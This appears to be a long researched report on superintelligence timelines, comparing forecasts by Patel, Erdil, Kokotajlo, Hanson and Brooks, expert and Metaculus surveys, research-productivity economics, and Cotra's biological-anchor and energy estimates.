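The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees with much of this and still expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that AI systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't replace his video editor. But he thinks AI only has to become very good at AI research, where progress is unusually easy to measure. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from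 before 1700 could work out general relativity. Methods that do well on such tests tend to work elsewhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works well for text and images generally.

He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in any other field, so an AI that replaced them could too.

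That finding is about text that already exists, and filtering can't recover what a manager learned from a failed project if nobody wrote it down. Patel also discusses Cindy Wu's objection that turning a vague ability into something measurable, without letting the AI cheat, is most of the work of building general AI. His tests avoid part of her objection because they measure how fast a system learns, and a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need far fewer examples. It could also pool experience across copies. A thousand copies that each spent a month in a job would gather about 83 years of experience, though they still couldn't learn in that month how a ten-year project turns out. The argument from slow data is therefore strong as long as AI learns as it does now, but much weaker if somebody finds a better way.

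### Ege Erdil's dates

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is among the best-known forecasters with longer timelines. He debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives 2040 as Erdil's median for full automation. According to Patel, Erdil sees around a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%. In the debate, Erdil was slightly more sceptical, giving "10-20%" over the next three years, which runs to late 2029.

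Erdil traces the disagreement to one idea, the software-only singularity, in which AI companies have a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI uses that stock more efficiently to do AI research, the research produces still better AI, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it stops. The world might then get ten years of progress in six months. Erdil considers this possible but doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence in it. Without it, progress is limited by how fast companies can get more chips and data.

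Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and otherwise perhaps in 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate a lot after that, though he is less sure of it, and thinks faster research would fairly quickly fix weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data. Erdil doubts that research on a fixed stock of chips will go so fast.

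The two men agreed on more than Patel had expected. Neither thinks the difference between 20% and 50% is very large, and both think either figure calls for a serious plan. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if the world may need a treaty on superintelligence. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause development, but his 2040 median still allows for rapid progress next year. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest shop for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

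Erdil's timelines have shortened considerably. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his earlier estimate as 30 to 35 years or more before AI drives very fast economic growth, against 10 to 15 for his colleague Matthew Barnett. They disagreed mainly about whether acting independently over long periods is much harder for AI than specialised thinking. In a later interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that general AI was three decades away and that even reasoning models lacked the intelligence of animals. The episode description in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* gives their dates as 2045 or later and says they didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible. Erdil now puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at up to 20%.

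Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares dated predictions from well-known forecasters. Most of those who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, but everyone who made a change between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The post notes that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If Erdil expected his forecast to keep moving towards Kokotajlo's, he ought to change it now.

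In relative terms, Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are about as far apart as they were in 2023. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil recalled a discussion from November 2023 in which his expected wait was about three times Cotra's, and hers was about three times Kokotajlo's, so Erdil's was about nine times Kokotajlo's. Today Erdil expects to wait roughly thirteen years and Kokotajlo one or two, although for different milestones. Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation, which includes physical work, so superintelligence could arrive earlier.

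### An upper bound near 2050

The author of the forum post doesn't predict that superintelligence will take decades, and gives a 50% chance that takeoff happens by 2032. The post instead asks how long it could take if nobody finds a fundamentally better method than today's. The answer is a chain of four steps:

| Step | Time allowed | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over the whole process of building its successors, using current methods | – | 2028–2032 |
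| AI makes robots useful for most kinds of work | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 |
| Human industry converts to making robots, until robot-run industry can match it | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 |
| Robot-run industry grows a thousandfold | About 10 years | 2044–2050 |

The AI in the first step is general enough to eventually learn any job, but it learns slowly because each round of learning requires training a new model. It can't speed this up much by itself, since most of the time is spent waiting for training runs to finish, and growth in computing power is about to slow. It therefore has no great advantage over people in inventing better methods.

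It can make robots worth buying. The author bases the time for the next two steps on the car industry and on the growth in AI data centres after ChatGPT, which took five or six years to reshape chip production. Once robots can build more robots and the factories that make them, the shortage of human workers no longer limits growth. If the robot industry doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years.

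The author argues that with a thousand times the computing power, AI could build its successors a thousand times faster, doing a century of research in about five weeks. Since computing power would already be growing fast, the author expects AI to find the missing ideas before the thousandfold growth is complete, probably between 2040 and 2045 and certainly by 2050. In the comments, the author says takeoff will come by 2060 at the latest unless a ban, a pause or some other disruption prevents it.

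This argument's main strength is that it doesn't require an estimate of how hard the missing ideas are, because even 10,000 years of research at the old pace would take only ten years at a thousand times the speed. Its other assumptions are less secure.

The argument assumes that AI can take over the building of its successors by 2032, which many sceptics would reject. If it can't, the later steps don't begin, and by then the growth of computing power will have slowed. The author thinks today's best models are probably just short of what the first step needs. The argument therefore shows how long superintelligence could take if short timelines are right about automated research but wrong about what follows. It doesn't put a limit on the wait if current methods stall sooner.

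The assumption that robot-run industry doubles every year matters even more. If doubling took two years, the chain would end between 2054 and 2059, and if it took five, between 2084 and 2089. A commenter who thinks the author too pessimistic says that the robot industry has grown fivefold in 20 years, to 50 billion dollars, which is one doubling every eight or nine years. The commenter also cites optimistic projections of 2.5 trillion dollars by 2035, which would take a doubling about every year and a half. Robots that build robots could grow faster than either rate, but they would also have to expand mines, power stations and chip factories, and the slowest of these to expand would limit overall growth. The author's reasoning about chips implies that a thousandfold increase in computing power would need something like a thousandfold increase in EUV machines, or a replacement for them.

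More chips may also speed up learning by less than the author assumes. A training run is a long series of steps, each dependent on the one before. To make a month-long run a thousand times faster, developers would have to finish it in 44 minutes. They could more easily run a thousand experiments side by side, but that is less useful when each discovery depends on the last. However, the upper bound would still hold if the assumed speedup were fairly far off. If research went only 100 times faster, a century of it would still take one year.

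Several commenters thought investors would pay for robots well before they became profitable, as they have with data centres. The author answered that China buys about 85% of humanoid robots, and that schools and researchers account for roughly three-quarters of Chinese demand. The dispute hardly affects the upper bound, because early investment would only bring the dates forward. The growth rate of robot-run industry affects it much more. That rate can only be assumed, because no such industry exists, so 2050 reflects one plausible set of assumptions rather than a firm limit.

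### What surveys of experts predict

Most surveys of experts also point to decades, though they ask about milestones below superintelligence. Over three years, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is repeatedly surveying AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's results from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To meet the definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If they do agree by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

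The 2050 median applies only if it happens at all. An 80% chance that it ever happens, times a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so the median without that condition is later. This calculation is approximate because it multiplies medians that may come from different people.

The wording also means that forecasters are predicting what the panel will agree on, and the panel could reach agreement some time after the event. Critics objected that, for an earlier question of this type, the Forecasting Research Institute had presented predictions about the panel's future opinions as probabilities of the events themselves. The institute revised both its report and its post, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

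Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median date shows. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026 Patel remarked that GPT-6 can already do so. If he is right, these experts' forecasts were much too slow for mathematics and may be too slow for other abilities. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, so people who think slow data will hold AI back would expect it to do best there.

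AI Impacts, a research group, has run a separate series of surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It published the fourth in September 2026, with a headline date of 2042. Respondents answered in December 2024, when the best public model could complete tasks that take a person about 40 minutes, so the survey can't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, can change their answers at any time. Their dates are the earliest in this group:

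| Forecast | Answered | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, third survey | 2023 | Machines beat workers at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, third survey | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, fourth survey | December 2024 | Headline question | 2042 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that general AI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
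| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people who find AI exciting may be more likely to answer questions about it. The experts know the field better but have no particular track record of predicting dates. Neither group is obviously more accurate, and the 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 is partly due to different definitions.

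### Why "tasks" and "occupations" give different dates

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents forecast when unaided machines could do work better and more cheaply than people. The date for every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, although occupations consist of tasks. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

AI Impacts put the two versions to different people, so no individual researcher had to notice the contradiction. The occupation version also began with particular jobs, such as surgeon, and asked respondents to name one that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking of a very difficult job may well have led them to choose a later date for all jobs, while those who read "every task" may have pictured typical tasks.

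Respondents may also have taken "task" to mean something short and self-contained, while an occupation includes deciding what needs doing, learning on the job and being responsible for the result. Their answers would then make more sense and fit the evidence that AI does better on benchmarks than in real work. The survey can't show which explanation is correct.

The disagreement also appears in the early dates. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* gives 10% dates of 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, which are 4 and 14 years from 2023. The 50% dates are 24 and 93 years from 2023. In both cases, the wait for occupations is between three and a half and four times as long, as if respondents thought that milestone was several times further away.

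This report defines superintelligence by cognitive tasks, so the date when machines could do every job, including physical ones, is too strict a measure. Outperforming ordinary workers also doesn't require a machine to far exceed the best humans, as superintelligence would. The 2026 expert panel avoided the first problem by leaving out mainly physical occupations. Its conditional date of 2050 is much closer to AI Impacts' date for tasks than to its date for occupations, which suggests that physical work accounts for some of the 69-year gap between those two dates. We can't tell how much, because the panel answered three years later and included different people.

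## The case that it could take a century or more

A few researchers have predicted that even human-level AI, a lower threshold than superintelligence, will not arrive until the 22nd century or later. The case for such a long wait rests on three claims: each step of technical progress takes more research than the last, the number of people who can do that research may soon shrink, and intelligence has many parts that nobody yet knows how to build. None of these claims implies that superintelligence is impossible.

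### More research for each doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how fast the cost of progress rises. They begin with a piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity here means yearly percentage growth per researcher. If it stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology doubling at regular intervals forever, but if it falls, each doubling needs more researchers. The economists count researchers by dividing what firms spend on research by the average pay of highly educated workers. This gives the number of such workers the money could hire, regardless of what the firms actually spend it on.

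The clearest case of falling research productivity in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, doubling about every two years. Over the same period, research effort at chipmakers and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. Most of the paper's alternative measures give a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel's spending gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its own growth explains much of that number.

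They found declines almost everywhere else they looked:

| Area | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% |
| Crop yields | About 5% |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | About 5% |
| Individual firms, on average | About 10% |
| The whole US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% |

The last row, a 41-fold fall, matters because productivity could fall within every existing technology and still hold steady overall if people kept inventing new ones. The American figures show no sign that new technologies had this effect.

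One critic, writing in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, the next one adds about 32 million times as many transistors as the first did, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. This is a fair complaint about the paper's title, but it makes little difference to AI forecasts, which usually measure the remaining gap in orders of magnitude and so depend on how much research effort each doubling takes.

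On the chip figures, each doubling of density takes about 14% more research than the one before. If research effort keeps growing at its past rate, chip density rises 100,000-fold in 33 years. If the number of researchers stops growing, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the same gain takes about 120 years. A gap that looks like a few decades' work can therefore take more than a century to close, even if no one hits a barrier. Keeping the old pace for a century would require research effort to grow about 800-fold.

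These calculations apply to chips, and returns to research on AI software may fall faster or more slowly. They also don't show how many doublings superintelligence needs.

### A shrinking supply of researchers

If progress depends on ever more researchers, a falling population is a problem. A country needs slightly more than two births per woman to keep its population steady. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) uses United Nations figures of 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan, and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. Charles Jones, who also worked on the research productivity paper, asked what economists' standard growth models predict if the birth rate for the whole world also falls too low to keep the population steady.

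In the more realistic version of his model, knowledge grows according to this rule:

growth rate of knowledge = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge and N is the population. β measures how much harder new ideas become as knowledge accumulates, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and α is a constant. If the population shrinks by a fixed percentage η every year, knowledge never grows beyond a ceiling:

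ceiling ÷ present knowledge = (1 + βg / λη)^(1/β)

Here g is the present growth rate of knowledge. Jones takes β and λ from the research on falling productivity and sets both g and η at 1% a year. In the resulting outcome, which he calls the Empty Planet, income per person levels off 60–90% above today's while the population shrinks towards zero.

The slowdown is gradual. Jones estimates that knowledge would take 85 to 133 years to rise halfway to its ceiling if the population fell by 0.5% a year. For a 1% annual decline, his formula gives 49 to 73 years. If superintelligence required more knowledge than the ceiling allows, people would never invent it in this model.

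Jones says his results are not a forecast. He says the future could turn out differently if AI helps produce ideas, medicine drastically reduces deaths, or groups with large families come to make up most of the population.

The economist Robin Hanson draws a stronger conclusion from similar reasoning. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he expects the world's population to peak in about thirty years and then decline, and the economy and the rate of innovation to decline with it. *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* gives the rule he relies on, which is that if the economy falls to some percentage of its peak, the rate of innovation falls to at most the same percentage of its peak. Innovation would not regain its old pace until the economy regained its old size, or later if people had lost the habit of innovating. Hanson thinks that could plausibly take many centuries. He makes an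 exception for cheap human-level AI, which could replace the missing workers if it came before the decline had gone too far.

Hanson's rule allows a good deal of progress before innovation, as he puts it, grinds to a halt. In an economy that shrinks by 1% a year, all the later innovation adds up to as much as 100 years at the peak rate. If superintelligence still needed 50 years of work at that rate when the decline began, the work would take 69 years. If it needed 80, the work would take 161, and if it needed more than 100, people would not finish until the economy grew again. Population decline can add centuries to the wait, but only if a great deal of work remains when it starts.

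### Hanson's estimate of the distance

In 2012, Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, tried to measure how much work remains. He went back that year to a conference on probability in AI, his old specialty. As he explains in *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked himself and a few others with twenty years' experience how much of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability the field had covered in that time. They said about 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

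At 5% every twenty years, the whole distance takes 400 years, and at 10% it takes 200, which is where the often-repeated figure of two to four centuries comes from. In the post, Hanson himself concluded more vaguely that it would take at least a century, and perhaps a great many, if progress continued at the same rate.

Over the next five years he put the question to researchers in other subfields, asking them to judge each field as people had understood it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they might define their field by whatever had gone well since. Some of the answers were:

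| Researcher | Subfield | Year | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | None |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | None |
| Claire Cardie | Language processing | 2013 | 20% | Not given |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | Slower |
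| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| Jeff Legault | Robotics | 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last five years |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Not given |

Rossi's answer implies that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that meets a set of conditions) still had 90% of the way to go to human level. But two other researchers, Kautz and Boi Faltings, told Hanson that such programs had already reached human level twenty years earlier. The three probably mean different things by the term.

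The sample was also small and informal. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same method to Hanson's answers and to a larger 2016 survey of experts. It assumed that AI keeps progressing at the average rate researchers have seen, and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. The resulting estimate was 372 years from Hanson's answers and 36 years from the larger survey. A method whose results differ tenfold depending on who is asked can't by itself support an estimate of centuries.

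The answers Hanson got from researchers conflicted with other forecasts from their field. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) noted that experts who simply named a date expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years. She suggested, among other explanations, that Hanson may have happened to reach people who worked in slow subfields or were hard to impress.

Since then, progress in language has most clearly undermined the assumption of a steady rate. In 2016, Kautz's estimate of 10% progress in twenty years implied another 180 years at that pace. ChatGPT appeared less than seven years later. Even the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose predicted dates are among the latest anyone has given, wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that such systems' performance "pushes way past the old comparisons" of the Turing test. Several of the researchers Hanson asked from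 2014 onwards had already noticed their fields speeding up. Even a modest acceleration greatly shortens the estimate. A field that has covered 5% in twenty years needs another 380 years at a steady pace, but only about 66 if the pace doubles every twenty years.

Other subfields have progressed much less. Brooks reports that suction grippers have become far better at picking objects out of jumbled piles, but that progress on robot hands with fingers has been very slow and that machine learning hasn't sped it up. Dollar's estimate for robotic grasping has therefore held up better than Kautz's for language. But grasping is partly physical, and a system could far exceed people at cognitive work without good hands.

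The original answers may also have been too optimistic. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success teaches people more about what human-level AI involves, so the goal seems to recede almost as fast as the field approaches it. If so, researchers in 2012 could have overestimated how far they had come. Asking them to judge the field by its old goals doesn't solve this, because those goals may have left out much of what intelligence requires.

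In an undated forecast, Hanson says that artificial general intelligence probably won't arrive until 2150. That is about forty years earlier than the most optimistic date his 2012 figures imply, but still later than almost anyone else's forecast. Impressive demonstrations convinced him in 1983 that AI was close, and he left graduate school to work on it. He says that similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging how far there is to go. This history is a good reason to distrust demonstrations, but a weaker reason to ignore systems that people now pay for and use at work.

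### How many parts are missing

Hanson expects a long wait partly because he thinks intelligence is a large collection of tools, few of them fully general. He thinks researchers must develop most of these tools before a machine can match people across the board. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he doubts that AI progress will be "lumpy" enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning. He expects many small advances rather than a single large one.

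Superintelligence could take a century if it requires several abilities that AI still lacks. Suppose AI lacks ten, and researchers have an even chance of finding how to build any given one within twenty years. If each search succeeds or fails independently, with the same chance of success every year, the chance of finding all ten within twenty years is about one in a thousand. Even with researchers working on all ten at once, it would take about 78 years to reach an even chance of having them all, because they have to wait for the slowest search.

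The weak point is the assumption that the ten abilities will be discovered independently. In Hanson's survey, language, analogy and knowledge representation were separate subfields with separate experts. Today large language models do work from all three. If one method supplies seven of the ten abilities, only three remain to be found, and the time to reach an even chance of having all ten drops from 78 years to about 46. If one more discovery supplied the last three, the time would drop to 20 years.

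Progress since 2012 suggests that there are fewer and more general parts than Hanson supposed. We don't know how many are left, because the abilities that language models acquired may have been the ones most similar to each other. Learning continuously from experience may be one part that still needs its own solution. Brooks predicted in 2018 that companies would deploy conversational agents with long-term context by 2025. In January 2026 he judged this too optimistic, because language models would need some form of memory for past events and probably a way to keep updating themselves.

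### Rodney Brooks's dates

In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) asked leading AI researchers for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of human-level AI. Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum company iRobot, said 2200 and added that it was "just a guess", according to the interview text in Luckbox. The futurist Ray Kurzweil said 2029. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that Brooks called that forecast nonsense and expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by then. The average of the 18 answers was about 2099, or about 2093 without Brooks.

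Brooks soon thought he had been too optimistic. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, written in 2019, he said he wished he had answered 2300. He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to drive a car as well as a person, so it can't arrive before self-driving cars that can go anywhere. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, thought such cars would join ordinary traffic over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that human-level AI would take at least that long, and he believed it would take much longer.

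The logic is sound if building the technology takes 30 to 50 years. But Urmson was describing how long driverless cars would take to spread, which also depends on factories, regulators and buyers. A laboratory could build a capable driverless car decades before such cars were common. The evidence so far is mixed. Waymo ran driverless taxis in five major American cities in 2025, but people still step in when its cars can't handle a situation. During a power cut in San Francisco that December, cars at dark traffic lights sent requests for confirmation faster than staff could respond, and stationary taxis blocked junctions.

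On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he has promised to review them every year until 2050. In his eighth and latest scorecard, he concludes that they have held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. He had predicted that the next big idea in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published the key paper. Language models fit that description, though he admits he did not foresee that they would be it.

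He also made new predictions for the decade to 2036. He expects the dexterity of humanoid robots in actual use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. He thinks researchers will explore alternatives to today's artificial neurons but won't have found a clear winner. He expects language model developers to compete mainly over ways to control their models' output.

In the middle of 2026 he settled several older predictions early. As Brooks explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he now considers it certain that before 2028 no company will deploy a robot that gives elderly people physical help with a range of tasks, or one that carries parcels from a van into a house. That leaves 19 predictions open. Three of them bear most directly on machine intelligence:

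| Milestone | Brooks's date |
|---|---|
| An AI system with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or that of people, as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 |

This record deserves some weight, because people called Brooks a pessimist in 2018 and progress has mostly been even slower than he expected. But most of his successes concern machines that act in the physical world, or how quickly people adopt them. He warns against confusing the speed of research with the speed of deployment, and a superintelligence could exist in a laboratory before anyone deployed it. "No earlier than" predictions are also easy to get right with a cautious date, since they fail only if the event happens before it. None of his settled predictions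 tests the date of 2200, which he has never derived from a calculation.

Brooks's comparison with animals shows how much an assessment of AI depends on the standard used. AI systems now do mathematics that few people can, but by his standard they still rank below a mouse because they have no continuing existence from one day to the next. It is doubtful that a superintelligence needs such an existence, since it might learn from long experience in a very different way from an animal.

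### When AI does part of the research

The population argument assumes that people do the research, and both Jones and Hanson recognise that AI could overturn it. That could happen well before AI surpassed human researchers. If AI doubled what each researcher achieves and never improved again, it would make up for about 70 years of population decline at 1% a year. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace, largely because of AI, covers only one company, and science in general may not gain as much. But on Hanson's dates, AI tools have about thirty years to spread before the decline begins. Population decline could delay superintelligence by centuries only if AI's contribution to research stays small for most of this century.

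The evidence that progress takes more and more resources is harder to dismiss. Rapid improvement in 2025 and 2026 doesn't contradict it, because AI companies were also increasing their spending and computing power very quickly. If that growth slows, the chip figures give good reason to expect progress to slow too. AI researchers would still face harder problems after solving the easy ones.

AI can increase the amount of research effort. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by dividing research spending by the pay of human researchers. If AI could do the same work for a tenth of the cost, the same budget would buy ten times the effort, and companies could expand that effort without waiting for more people to grow up and train as researchers. A wait of more than a century therefore requires either that AI remains unable to do most research, or that the effort needed for each advance grows faster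 than automated effort can.

The argument from missing parts bears on the first of these possibilities, and the 2026 results don't settle it. 80,000 Hours lists the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI. People have tried to measure it with simulated vending-machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with this kind of complex work. If they lack one general ability, such as learning on the job, a single discovery could fix most of the problem. If each kind of messy work needs its own solution, AI could keep speeding up research for decades while people still did the parts it couldn't.

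## How much computation evolution used, and whether that caps the difficulty

Nobody can list the parts of intelligence that AI still lacks, but evolution found all the parts that people have. It did so without foresight, because mutations are random and natural selection keeps whatever helps an animal leave descendants in its present surroundings. Researchers who know what they are looking for should therefore need no more computation than evolution used. An estimate of that computation would cap the difficulty of the problem, and we could then use the growth rate of computing power to calculate the maximum number of years needed to reach it.

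The argument assumes that a search of this size would usually succeed, although observers exist only on planets where it did. It also applies only to human-level AI, because evolution never got further. Extending it to superintelligence requires assuming that the next step isn't vastly harder than the earlier ones. In the count described below, the last 10 million years, which include all the time since our ancestors split from those of gorillas, contribute only about 3% of the total, so another step of that size would hardly change it.

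### Cotra's count

The standard estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which she wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to forecast transformative AI (TAI). She counted the operations of every nervous system from the earliest animals with neurons to modern humans:

computation = time × animals alive at once × operations per animal per second

Cotra's evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation animals have performed since neurons appeared, roughly 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded to 10¹⁶. Most animals at any moment are tiny, so she took the nematode, a small worm, as the average. There are somewhere between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes, and she assumed that each performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second. With 10²¹ worms, the total is 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

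In the same passage, Cotra also described the time as a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which would raise the total to 3 × 10⁴¹. The difference is small compared with the hundredfold uncertainty about the number of worms.

Using worms to represent all animals is fairly reasonable. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would add 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, a little less than the worms' total, and for most of history there were far fewer people or none. A more serious omission is everything that happened outside neurons. Cotra thought modelling the DNA of the simplest animals might take more computation than modelling their nerves. She didn't adjust for this or for the ways researchers could improve on natural selection, which would lower the estimate. She hoped the two omissions would roughly offset each other.

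The evolution anchor was the highest of her six estimates, and she gave it a weight of 10%. She treated it as a probable ceiling on the computation needed, and put another 10% on the possibility that transformative AI would need more. She thought 25% would be defensible but saw no case for 50%.

### The lifetime anchor

Cotra's lowest anchor assumes that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

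She doubted that so little computation would be enough, because AI models needed far more examples than people do, babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and physics, and manufactured devices tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to make than their natural counterparts. She raised the median to 10²⁷, then to about 10²⁸ because companies could already afford amounts near the bottom of the range and hadn't produced anything transformative with them.

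Google's language model PaLM passed the unadjusted figure by 2022, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to Epoch AI. A more recent run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would amount to 500 human lifetimes of computation. The result doesn't depend much on the speed assumed for the brain, since even Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second gives only 10²⁶ operations for a lifetime.

No such run has produced a superintelligence, so a lifetime's worth of operations isn't enough with the methods developers have used. The lifetime anchor is no longer useful as a lower bound, because developers reached it years ago and it implies no further wait even if it is a true minimum. It may not be a minimum, since a learning method better than the brain's could need fewer operations. On the other hand, the lifetime count leaves out evolution's search, the results of which are already in a newborn's brain. We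 can't predict from a count of operations how soon someone will find a method that lets machines learn as efficiently as people do.

### From a ceiling to a number of years

Suppose the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap to the evolution anchor is then 14.3 orders of magnitude. The current record may well be higher, but an error of a factor of ten would change the gap by only one order of magnitude in fourteen. The growth rate makes far more difference:

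| What grows | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to 10⁴¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs, on a fast assumption | 5-fold | 0.70 | 20 |
| Training runs, on Epoch AI's figures | 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 26 |
| Training runs and algorithms together | 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 14 |
| Computation per dollar, with spending fixed | 1.3-fold | 0.12 | 120 |

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on Cotra's forecast, gives the second and third rates. In the third, better algorithms count as extra computing power. The last rate is Cotra's assumption that the price of computation halves every two and a half years.

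Given the limits on money and chips described earlier, companies can't keep up any of the first three rates for long. The slowest rate has a limit too. Cotra expected prices to stop falling after a millionfold improvement, which covers six of the 14.3 orders of magnitude. In her estimate, better algorithms could also reduce the evolution anchor by up to five orders of magnitude. Even if developers could still get both improvements in full, 3.3 orders of magnitude would remain, and they would have to spend about 2,000 times as much on a single run.

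In her model, these limits nearly stop progress towards the ceiling. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a forum post, notes that if the evolution anchor is right, the chance that anyone can afford transformative AI doesn't reach 50% until around 2090, and then stays near 50%. A ceiling on computation gives an upper bound on time only if developers can eventually afford that much computation.

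### The energy it would take

Energy is a harder limit than money. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule ordinary silicon chips could ever perform. (CMOS is the technology behind nearly all of today's processors, and this is the same Erdil who expects full automation around 2040.)

The calculation starts from Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information, which is a few times 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times as much energy to hold a bit reliably, and each operation requires between 30 and 3,000 transistors to switch. If switching were the only use of energy, a chip could perform about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule. But a chip must also charge the wires between its transistors, which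 on today's chips probably takes more energy than the switching does. With both uses included, the central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. That is about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time of the estimate.

The energy for the evolution anchor follows directly:

10⁴¹ FLOP ÷ (4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ joules

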